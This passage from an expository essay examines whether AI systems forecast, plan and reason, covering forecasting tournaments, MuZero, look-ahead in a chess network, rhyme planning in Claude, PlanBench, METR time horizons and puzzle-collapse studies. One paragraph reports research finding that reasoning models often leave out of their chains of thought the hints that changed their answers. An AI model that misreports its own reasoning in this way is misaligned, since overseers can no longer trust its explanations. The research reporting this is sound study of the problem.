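The main comparison pits a team of ten leading bots against ten professional forecasters. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is the professionals' log loss minus the bots' log loss, multiplied by 100, so a negative score means that the professionals did better. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots clearly lost, averaging −20.03 over 93 questions of all types. In spring 2026 they averaged −1.25 over 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. On yes-or-no questions alone, their score rose from −14.8 to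 −2.51, so their average log loss was now only about 0.025 higher than the professionals'. The professionals still did better on 64% of all the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

The summer 2026 tournament was closer still. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the bots, far too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Samples of this size cannot show that the teams are equal, and four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every individual bot, compared with nine in spring. Even so, Metaculus's February projection that machines would pass the professionals by mid-2027 no longer looks rash.

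A bot has also won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition in which people and machines forecast topical questions. In summer 2025 a bot from the London company Mantic came eighth out of 549. In spring 2026 a bot from another company, Preseen, came third, behind two people, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. A bot first won on 5 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems took first, second and fifth place and people took third and fourth. The winner appears to have been a bot called laertes, since CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) names it as the only entrant to beat Mantic.

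The Cup is weaker evidence than the matches against professionals. Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025) reports a Metaculus engineer's warning about the 2025 result that most entrants are amateurs, some of whom answer only a handful of questions. Contestants also earn points for answering more questions, which is easy for a machine. *ai forecasting in 2026* describes a bot that came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants in spring 2026, but only 33rd out of the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

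A badly overconfident forecaster would struggle to score so close to the professionals, because log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. The best bots must therefore be reasonably well calibrated overall, or very good at telling likely events from unlikely ones. But Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, acknowledges that AI forecasters are sometimes too confident and sometimes misapply probability, but adds that people do both too.

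Conditional questions, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock market crash, are harder. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a Forecasting Research Institute test from about a year earlier, in which AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts there thought that the systems had improved since but were still behind the best human forecasters. Causal questions go further, because they concern the effects of intervening. For the robot, a queue is good evidence that the bridge is closed, but sending the queuing cars home would not open it. A forecaster can learn that queues and closures occur together without learning which one would change if someone altered the other.

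### If brains are prediction machines too

Some neuroscientists and philosophers think that brains also work mainly by prediction. In this view, called predictive processing, higher levels of the brain continually predict the signals from the levels below. The lower levels send back the difference between the predicted and actual signals, the prediction error, and the brain revises its prediction to reduce the error. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built a network that works this way in *Predictive Coding in the Visual Cortex* (1999). After they trained it on natural images, some of its units responded more to short lines than to long ones, as some cells in the visual cortex do.

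The view also explains certain illusions. The inside of a hollow mask looks like a face bulging outwards, supposedly because the brain's strong expectation that faces are convex outweighs the visual evidence. In *Whatever Next?* (2013), Andy Clark extends the account to action. The brain predicts the sensations a movement would bring, and the body moves to make the prediction true.

If predictive processing is right, people also only predict, so the fact that a system only predicts doesn't show that it doesn't think. But it would not follow that language models think. The brain predicts what its senses will receive, much of which depends on what its own body does next, and it keeps learning from its errors throughout life. A language model in pretraining predicts text that people have already written, and its weights normally stay fixed while it is in use. Predictive processing is also a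 claim about how the brain works from moment to moment, whereas next-token prediction is a training target that a network could meet by many different internal methods.

Good evidence shows that brains make predictions, but there is much less agreement that prediction explains nearly everything they do. A well-known objection to the broader claim is that an animal that wanted only to avoid surprise would find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Defenders reply that animals have built-in expectations of being fed and warm, so a hungry animal in a dark room is making a large prediction error. Critics answer that describing hunger as a prediction doesn't explain why the animal looks for food when it could revise the prediction instead.

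## Planning by looking ahead

Planning means comparing the predicted results of possible actions before performing any of them. It requires a model to work out what each action would lead to, predictions of how likely each result is, and a standard for ranking the results. The delivery robot's standard is travel time.

If the bridge is open with probability p, the bridge road takes an average of

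10p + 30(1 − p) = 30 − 20p minutes

compared with 16 on the valley road. At the usual p of 0.80, this gives the bridge road its winning average of 14. If the robot sees a queue, p drops to 0.47, the average rises to about 20.6, and the valley road wins. The choice turns at p = 0.70, where 30 − 20p equals 16. At 0.60 the robot should therefore take the valley road even though the bridge is probably open. A closed bridge would cost it 14 minutes compared with the valley, and an open one would save only 6.

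Looking at the queue before choosing saves about a minute and a half per trip. Out of 100 mornings, the robot takes 16 minutes on each of the 34 with a queue and an average of 10.6 minutes on the other 66, so its overall average is 12.4 minutes.

But an engineer could do these sums once and program the robot to take the valley road if there is a queue and the bridge otherwise. This robot would also average 12.4 minutes, without comparing the routes. The engineer did the planning, and the robot only stores the result. Most disputes about planning in machines are about whether a machine made a good choice by comparing its options or by following a stored plan.

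### Searching a tree of possible moves

Most plans have more than one step, and the possibilities multiply quickly. If every chess position had 30 legal moves, there would be 810,000 ways to play the next four. Programs therefore search the possible moves selectively. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), uses a method called Monte Carlo tree search. A neural network estimates which moves are worth trying (the policy) and who is likely to win from a position (the value). The search follows a promising line of moves, then uses the estimated value of the final position to update the ratings of the moves that led there. It returns more often to moves that turn out well, and after hundreds of rounds the program favours the move it has visited most.

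AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules, so it could always work out what position a move would produce. Its successor, MuZero, had to learn this. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three learned functions:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The function h turns the observations so far, such as images of the board, into a starting internal state. The function g takes an internal state and a hypothetical action, and gives the immediate reward and the next internal state. The function f takes any internal state and gives the policy and the value. MuZero runs its tree search with g in place of the rules, simulating 800 lines of play per search in board games and 50 in Atari video games. This is the "offline" use of a model that Craik had in mind, since MuZero tries out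 moves internally without changing the real board.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. But its model may represent much less of the world than a road map does, because training requires only that the internal states give the right rewards, policies and values, not that they match the board.

We know the search compares possible moves because we can read the code that does it. But when Schrittwieser and colleagues tested the trained program on Atari games with a single simulation, so that it chose moves by the policy alone, it still played well. They suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search, because training had repeatedly adjusted it to match the search's choices. MuZero may then be a little like somebody who once worked out the best route to the office and now drives it without planning.

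### Testing for habit

Animal psychologists have a test for this difference. In a 1981 experiment, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, away from the lever, they gave some of the rats pellets followed by an injection that caused nausea, which made the pellets unattractive to those rats. Finally, they returned the rats to the lever but delivered no pellets, so the rats could not learn from new experience that pressing now produced something unpleasant.

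Psychologists use a procedure called outcome devaluation to separate two kinds of behaviour that look identical during training. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets, and the pellets are then made unappealing. If the rat was pressing because it expected a pellet and wanted one, it should now press less, but if it was pressing out of habit, it should carry on. Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed less. In later work, Adams found that rats with much longer training kept pressing at nearly the old rate.

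The corresponding test of a machine is to change what an outcome is worth, leave the machine's map unchanged, and check its first choice before it receives any new rewards. Suppose the robot starts delivering ice cream, which melts after 20 minutes, so all that matters is arriving before then. The valley road is now fast enough every morning, but the bridge road is fast enough on only 80% of mornings. As with the new tunnel, a robot that compares results will switch to the valley road at once, while one with a settled habit will keep taking the bridge road.

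The test can produce false positives and false negatives. A robot with one stored rule for speed and another for punctuality would pass without comparing anything, so testers should choose a change that the designers did not anticipate and the training did not cover. A machine can also look ahead and still fail. In Ms. Pac-Man, one of MuZero's games, the player collects pellets for points. If pellets took points away instead, MuZero's search would presumably keep steering towards them, because it would compare lines of play using rewards learned under the old rules.

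### Looking ahead inside a chess network

MuZero's search is conventional code that repeatedly calls a network. It is harder to tell whether a network can look ahead by itself, in a single pass from input to output. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues investigated this with Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program that normally uses tree search, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They removed the search and kept only the policy network, which takes a position and gives a probability for every legal move. Even without search, the network is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

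"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles that the chess network Leela solves and a weaker version doesn't. In a typical one, the player sacrifices a knight, the opponent has to capture it, and the player's rook then gives checkmate. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows. If Leela finds the knight move by looking ahead, the network should represent the rook move internally before the knight moves.

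Leela keeps separate internal activity for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test whether it looks ahead. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker network. They then copied the activity for one square from the altered position into Leela's processing of the original. The square where the follow-up move would land mattered far more than most others. In one of the middle layers, replacing its activity cut the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the largest effect from any other square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

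They also found a component that often carries information from the follow-up move's square back to the first move's square. Blocking that connection meant setting one number, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, this was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A simple probe could read the follow-up move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

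The interventions are strong evidence that Leela uses information about a move it cannot yet make. They don't show how often it does this, because the puzzles were chosen because they require looking ahead. They also don't show that Leela compares alternatives, since Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play per puzzle and say they did not test for this.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) addressed this gap with 609 puzzles in which Leela was about equally likely to begin either of two good lines. Interfering with the follow-up move in one line often made Leela more likely to begin the other, as expected if the network weighs the two against each other. Cruz also found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves, although a probe read these poorly. He concedes that his methods cannot distinguish true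 planning from sophisticated pattern matching, but the same component seemed to do the same job for moves at different distances, which is some evidence against a separate memorised trick for each case.

Leela learned by imitating the results of tree search, much as MuZero's policy did. So a network trained this way may learn to look ahead somewhat itself, as well as store good moves.

But looking ahead doesn't always determine which move Leela plays. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if its processing stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, they found the winning move at an intermediate layer but a different move in the final output. Jenner's tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was working. In 97% of them, Leela's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the correct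 move than after the one it chose.

Leela's late layers favour safe, quiet moves over sacrifices. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the network's activity against this preference, Leela found the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. An ordinary tree search chooses a move by comparing the outcomes it looks ahead to, but in Leela looking ahead is one influence among several, and a general preference for caution can outweigh it.

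### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

Language models write one token at a time, so they might choose a rhyme only when they reach the end of a line of verse. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

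Lindsey and colleagues used an auxiliary network to separate the model's activity into "features", patterns that each tend to respond to one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes the most telling experiment, in which they suppressed those two features and added one for "green" at various positions in the text. The ending changed only when they did this at the line break. In 25 other poems, adding a feature for a new word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time, and the model also changed the earlier words in the line so that the new ending made sense.

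That last result matters for whether this is planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a model that always writes the same word is perfectly predictable but has no plan. They therefore set two conditions for planning. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word, and must also cause it to write earlier words that prepare for it. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so this example meets only the first condition, while Haiku's couplet meets both.

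Haiku therefore picks a word to end the line and writes towards it. This is less than the robot does when it compares two roads. Two candidate words were active at once, but the experiments do not show that the model predicted how each line would turn out and chose the better one. Lindsey and colleagues also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

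Other models often behave differently. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani and Watts (2025) found that Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, improvises on the same poetry task. On programming problems, it switches between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next. For somewhat larger models, *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that intervening at the line break can steer the rhyme in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B.

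Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The larger models rhymed more than half the time and often represented a rhyme ahead of time, but even they did not prepare the rest of the line for it. The largest model did plan on a much shorter task. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", it represented "accountant" and therefore wrote "an" rather than "a". Removing the features for the planned word made the model worse at choosing "an".

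Jacopin tried to repeat the Anthropic result on four open models with up to 2.6 billion weights. Steering had an effect only at or just before the end of the text, where the rhyme was due, and it changed what the model wrote in only two of seven combinations of model, features and rhyme. In case he had chosen the wrong features, he also replaced all of the model's activity at the line break with activity from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he left the activity alone. He thinks this limits where the finding applies but doesn't refute it, since his models were far smaller than Haiku.

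Size probably explains part of the difference. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) finds that information about the coming rhyme becomes easier to read at the line break as Gemma-3 models grow from 1 to 27 billion weights. This trend comes only from probes. Nobody has repeated the full experiment on a model as large as today's best models.

### Plans that a program can check

A language model can also write out a whole plan before anyone acts on it, so the plan itself can be graded. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University built a test called PlanBench to do this. Many of its problems involve rearranging stacks of blocks one block at a time. A program checks each plan, which passes only if every move is legal and the last one reaches the goal.

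In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati report that GPT-4 solved about 35% of 600 such problems. When they replaced the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words, without changing the problems' structure, GPT-4 solved fewer than 5%. A conventional planning program, which searches through the possible moves, solves both versions because the names don't affect its search. Kambhampati argues that models like GPT-4 retrieve something close to the plans in their training text. Millière and Buckner count him and his co-authors among the critics who attribute language models' abilities to memorisation and shallow pattern matching.

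The criticism seems right for GPT-4 on these problems, but it fits later models less well. The same study tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. Remembering plans under their usual names can hardly explain how it solved half of the renamed problems, although the large drop shows that the names still mattered. Its score fell to about 24% on problems that needed at least 20 steps. In 2025 Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many problems from a recent planning competition as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. Renaming still lowered every language model's score in their tests, but by less than earlier studies had reported.

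These scores come from the text of the answers, so they cannot show how the models found their plans. Software added around a model can make the results even harder to interpret. Kambhampati and colleagues recommend letting a language model propose plans and a separate program reject the faulty ones until one passes. The combined system compares possible actions with the goal before acting, but the model inside it might only be guessing well.

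### Agents on long tasks

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that language agents can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the agents on the same ones. An agent's "50% time horizon" is how long a task takes a person when the agent has a 50% chance of completing it. An agent with a two-hour horizon therefore fails about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though the agent itself may take more or less time.

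The horizons have grown quickly. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR puts GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR's highest figure is "at least 16 hours", for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it added to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026.

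METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the Mythos figure shows only that the model has reached the limit of what those tasks can reliably measure. In March 2026, METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

An agent that finishes a 12-hour programming task has probably done some planning, but the length of the task doesn't measure how much. A long task can consist of many short steps, each with an error message that shows what to fix next, and an agent can get through many such steps without looking far ahead. The surrounding software also helps by keeping a record. Goldstein and Levinstein are similarly cautious about language models that play games. They think the models' behaviour suggests rich plans but doesn't settle whether the models have them.

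Many agents write their plans into the record of their work, which makes it easy to test whether those plans guide what they do. Researchers could change a written plan, leave everything else the same, and see whether the agent's later steps follow the new version. If they do, the agent was using the written plan. If the agent carries on as before, the plan may have been only commentary, or the agent may have noticed that the new version was worse and worked out a better one.

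## Reasoning from premises to conclusions

Reasoning means drawing a conclusion from premises that support it. In deductive reasoning, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Deduction was one of the first kinds of thinking that people programmed into a computer. The Logic Theorist, a 1956 program by Newell, Shaw and Simon, worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove, looking for axioms or earlier theorems from which it would follow. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the program proved 38 of the first 51 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead tried to derive mathematics from logic.

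### A derivation, line by line

Suppose the delivery robot took the bridge road this morning and arrived after 10 minutes. Its store contains three premises:

1. If the barrier was down, the bridge was closed.
2. If the bridge was closed, the trip took 30 minutes.
3. The trip did not take 30 minutes.

From these it can derive two more lines:

4. The bridge was not closed. (From 2 and 3.)
5. The barrier was not down. (From 1 and 4.)

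Both steps use modus tollens, the rule that "not P" follows from "if P then Q" and "not Q". To get line 4, the program checks that line 2 has the form "if P then Q" and that line 3 denies the same Q. It then writes the denial of P. It needs no information about bridges, so the same steps would work if "the bridge was closed" were replaced throughout with "the wug was blicked".

Proof checkers apply this idea to serious mathematics. In Lean, one of the best known, a person or another program supplies a complete proof in a formal language, and a small core program checks every step. If h1, h2 and h3 are the three premises and b is the supposition that the barrier was down, the robot's whole derivation is

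fun b => h3 (h2 (h1 b))

The proof works from the inside out. Applying h1 to the supposition gives a closed bridge, and applying h2 to that gives a 30-minute trip. h3 contradicts the 30-minute trip, so the supposition must be false. Lean accepts the proof because each piece has the form that the next one requires, and would reject it if h1 and h2 were swapped.

Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, because the number of possible sequences of steps grows very quickly as the proof gets longer. Builders of early expert systems therefore kept to narrow fields. MYCIN, for example, could only diagnose blood infections. Using rules that its builders had collected from specialists, it diagnosed them almost as well as the specialists did.

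### What a rule-follower might lack

Many philosophers would deny that Lean reasons. They would say that a proof checker is just a very elaborate row of dominoes, going from one state to the next in a fixed order. They disagree about what it would need in order to reason. Millière and Buckner set out several accounts of inference, from the most demanding to the least.

Paul Boghossian's account (2014) is the most demanding of these. Under his "Taking Condition", a person infers a conclusion only if she takes her premises to justify it. Suppose a person believes that it is raining, and a blow to the head then makes her believe that the streets are wet. She did not infer the second belief from the first, although the first supports it.

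Lean does not meet this condition. It checks whether each step is allowed, which is a little like taking the premises to support the conclusion, but it has no beliefs about whether the premises are true, and so none to revise. A language model can write that the premises support the conclusion, and can withdraw the conclusion when somebody points out a fallacy. On Boghossian's account, this counts as reasoning only if the model has beliefs to revise and reaches the conclusion because of its assessment of the premises.

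A puzzle from Lewis Carroll raises a problem for the condition that a reasoner must take her premises to support her conclusion. If taking them to support it is one more belief, she has to combine that belief with the premises, then take this larger set to support the conclusion, and so on without end. At some point she has to just draw the conclusion. Critics also object that the condition excludes unconscious reasoning and most of what animals do.

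Nicholas Shea (2023) draws a distinction that is easier to apply to machines, between mental steps that depend on their particular content and steps that follow a procedure that works the same way whatever the content. A language model that has learned to write "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" is taking the first kind of step. Modus tollens is an example of the second kind, and Lean's steps are clearly content-independent too. A language model might take steps of both kinds, and its answers alone may not show which kind it used.

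Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum (2018) add two requirements. In what they call a bare inferential transition, the step is content-independent, the representations have parts arranged like the words in a sentence, and the rule is logical and leads from truths to truths. The thinker doesn't have to endorse the step or even notice it. Lean meets all of these requirements, at least if its formulas count as representations. The requirement about sentence-like parts is the hard one for a language model. The text it writes has such parts, but its internal activity consists of long lists of numbers, and it is an open question whether those have them too.

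Cameron Buckner's account sets a minimum for reasoning that animals without language can meet. The representations can be more like maps than sentences, and the rules can be rules of thumb that work well in the animal's surroundings. A language model would qualify if general procedures that respond to structure, rather than memorised pairs of inputs and outputs, guided its internal steps. The logic of the proof assistant Lean goes well beyond this minimum, but Lean has none of the flexibility that Buckner wanted to capture, because it makes no use of similarity and will reject a long proof over one misspelt name.

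The case that Lean reasons is therefore strongest on the accounts that emphasise logic. On every account except Boghossian's, whether a language model reasons depends mainly on what happens inside the network, which researchers can investigate.

### When the conclusion is believable

People are not very good at ignoring the content of an argument. Suppose that all students read, and that some people who read also write essays. It doesn't follow that some students write essays, since the essay writers might all be non-students. People often accept this argument, but they are much less likely to accept one of the same form which concludes that some students are professors. In an experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable.

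People show the same weakness in the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule. The correct answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, while the 3 can't break it whatever is on the back. Most people choose D and 3. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older and the cards show "beer", "soda", 25 and 16.

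In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave new problems of these kinds to people and to several language models, including Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. Both people and models judged arguments more accurately when the believable answer was also the logical one. Most of the models did significantly better on realistic versions of the card task than on arbitrary ones, and they generally got more right than the people did. The models also tended to be less confident on the arguments that people took longer to judge.

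Content effects alone don't show that the models can't reason, because people show these effects too. Lampinen and colleagues mention earlier work in which fewer than half of a group of mathematics students and academic mathematicians solved the arbitrary version of the card task. But similar mistakes don't show that models and people reason in the same way. The models may have picked up the mistakes from text that people wrote. They may also have learned for themselves that believable conclusions are usually true, which helps in predicting text. The models tested are now old and answered without writing out any reasoning, so the size of the effect needs to be measured again in current models.

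### Rules inside a network

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, looked directly for a content-independent procedure. They trained a small network on 450,000 short programs with lines such as "k=2", "j=k" and "w=j". The network had to give the value of the variable named in the last line. To find the value of w, it had to follow the chain from w to j to k to 2 and ignore chains that led elsewhere. The chains had up to four links.

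At first the network learned only that the answer was a number, and was right about 12% of the time. Then it learned to often give the number in the first or second line. This shortcut raised its accuracy to 56%, because long chains tend to begin near the top of a program. Much later it learned to follow the chains themselves, and got more than 99.9% of new programs right.

To see how the network did this, Wu and colleagues replaced parts of its internal activity with activity from a copy of the program that started from a different number. On many programs, the places where this changed the answer followed the chain from one variable to the next. The same components did this whichever letters and digits the program used, so the procedure is content-independent in Shea's sense. But the network still used its shortcut on some programs, which shows that a system can have a general procedure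 without always using it. When the answer was in the first line of a program with a longer chain, the number often went straight to the end instead of along the chain.

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 Medium, a small 2019 model trained on ordinary text, completes arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The early layers push the model towards answering "B", because "B" followed "All A are" earlier in the text. Other components detect that B has occurred twice, and one of them suppresses it. Later components carry the remaining candidate, C, to the end of the text. The model performed worse when the researchers disabled this circuit, and it could still do the task when they disabled the attention heads (the components that move information between words) outside the circuit.

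The circuit works for any letters, but it looks more like a method for avoiding a repeated word than a rule for preserving truth. It may satisfy Shea's description without being one of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's bare inferential transitions. With real words in place of letters, the model still needed the circuit, but components that carry general knowledge also affected the answer. When a valid conclusion is false, as in an argument that all pilots are blond, that knowledge can override the circuit. Kim and colleagues found similar patterns in larger and newer models, where more components were involved. This suggests that content effects could arise, in at least one way, when a network has a fairly general procedure but plausibility also affects its answer.

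Models can fail on familiar puzzles when small details are changed. Researchers found in 2023 that models could fail on variations of the question of whether a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers is heavier, presumably because the famous answer was so strongly associated with the wording. People fall for such questions too, but those who can easily solve advanced mathematics problems usually don't.

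### Writing the steps down

Most of the strongest language models now write a chain of thought before they answer. Engineers train them to do this in posttraining, often with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers.

Writing out intermediate steps helps because a network has a fixed number of layers, and information passes through each layer only once for every token the model writes. This limits how many steps the network can take in a single pass when each depends on the result of the one before, so a chain of variables can always be made too long for it to follow. But if the model writes "w is j", those words become part of its input, and it can look up j on the next pass. The number of steps it can take then grows with the length of the text. As Millière and Buckner report, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2024 that this lets such networks solve problems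 they could not solve in a single pass.

Models can still do a fair amount without a chain of thought. *Think Fast* (2026) measures tasks by how long they take people, and estimates the length at which models have a 50% chance of completing them without one. That length rises from just under a minute for GPT-4 to about three minutes for GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 62 minutes, and is partly due to tasks that are slow for people but easy for a model, such as reading a long record.

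A model's chain of thought may not be an accurate record of how it reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and selected the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In the rest, the models gave reasons for the answer but left out the hint that had changed it.

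Other experiments suggest that the written steps don't have to make sense. Millière and Buckner cite work by Kaya Stechly, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues in which the logical validity of the steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the answer was right. Models sometimes did better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps. The extra text may have helped by giving the network more passes in which to compute, whatever the words meant.

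These findings are good reasons not to trust a chain of thought as an explanation, but they don't show that the written steps never matter. When a problem needs more steps in a row than the model's layers allow, the model has to carry intermediate results in its text somehow, most obviously by writing them down. As with written plans, we can test whether a step matters by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes too.

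People can also be wrong about their own reasoning. In the 1970s, Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans found that people who had apparently chosen cards just because they matched the rule gave logical-sounding reasons for their choice. Nobody concluded that people cannot reason, but the finding showed that the reasons someone gives for an answer can come after the answer. On Boghossian's account, a conclusion reached that way isn't an inference from those reasons, whether a person or a machine gives them.

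### Towers, rivers and "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) that models with long chains of thought had a more basic problem. They tested the models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could increase gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

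The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, did well on small puzzles, but their performance collapsed on larger ones, starting at around seven or eight disks on the Tower of Hanoi. As the puzzles approached the size where this happened, the models began writing shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of room for longer ones. Giving them the algorithm, so that they only had to carry it out, did not help.

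*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written mostly by Claude Opus according to its acknowledgments, made several objections to the Apple team's study. The team had marked models wrong for failing to solve some river-crossing puzzles that had no solution, because the boat was too small for six or more pairs of passengers. On the Tower of Hanoi, models sometimes stopped early to avoid printing a very long list. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models usually wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

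The Apple team later dropped the impossible puzzles and the largest towers, but kept their conclusion. They replied that with eight disks, models made their first wrong move after about 40 of the 255 moves, long before they could run out of space. Models also failed river crossings with three pairs, which take only 11 moves. Programs that solve the Tower of Hanoi are so common in textbooks and on the web that a model can probably write one from memory.

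An independent test partly supported both sides. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that the length of the answer could not explain a failure. The model still struggled at around eight disks. But on river crossings that had a solution, it could solve puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

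A sudden collapse is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a solver understands the puzzle perfectly but makes a slip on one move in a hundred. Its chance of a flawless solution is

0.99^(2ⁿ − 1)

which is 73% for five disks, 28% for seven and 8% for eight. A careful clerk with that error rate would "collapse" at about the same point as the models. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows that slips can be dealt with. Its system split a 20-disk tower into single moves and had repeated calls to a language model vote on each one, and it completed more than a million moves correctly. People designed the split, however, so the model never had to organise the work.

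A steady error rate doesn't explain all the results, either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10, and being given a written procedure should have helped at least somewhat. The Apple results are best read as evidence that the models of early 2025 carried out long procedures unreliably. They don't show that the models couldn't reason at all, just as mistakes in long division don't show that a person can't do arithmetic.

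Newer models still have this weakness. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle. The models included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, both released in the second half of 2025. Accuracy again fell sharply beyond a certain difficulty, often by more than half, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. They take an abrupt fall as a sign of pattern matching because they think real reasoning would get worse gradually, but the clerk's arithmetic shows why that doesn't follow.

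Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, avoid this problem by testing one step at a time. The model has to find the next term in a hidden formula with many terms. At each step, the researchers supply the correct earlier terms and new examples of the formula's output, so earlier mistakes cannot accumulate. The model has to work out what the known terms contribute, remove it, and see what is left. Both leading and small models did worse as the number of terms grew, but this decline disappeared when the models could write and run a program.

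Whether that counts as the model's own reasoning depends partly on where one draws the model's boundary. The Apple team compare tool use to a student using software in an integration exam meant to test the student's understanding. The comparison is fair if the question is about the model alone. But to write the right program for an unfamiliar problem, the model has to work out what needs doing, which is a large part of reasoning. Conventional code then carries out the steps, which computers have done reliably since the Logic Theorist.

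### Mathematics, checked and unchecked

The same kinds of model that fail at long puzzles have become very good at mathematics. Millière and Buckner report that these models are increasingly able to solve advanced competition problems that require a valid step-by-step proof, so guessing the final answer is not enough.

People still have to check the proofs that computers produce, but this can be hard, and a mistake could easily go unnoticed. In 1977 Kenneth Appel, Wolfgang Haken and John Koch published a proof, produced partly by computer, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, parts of it are too complex for mathematicians to verify without a computer's help.

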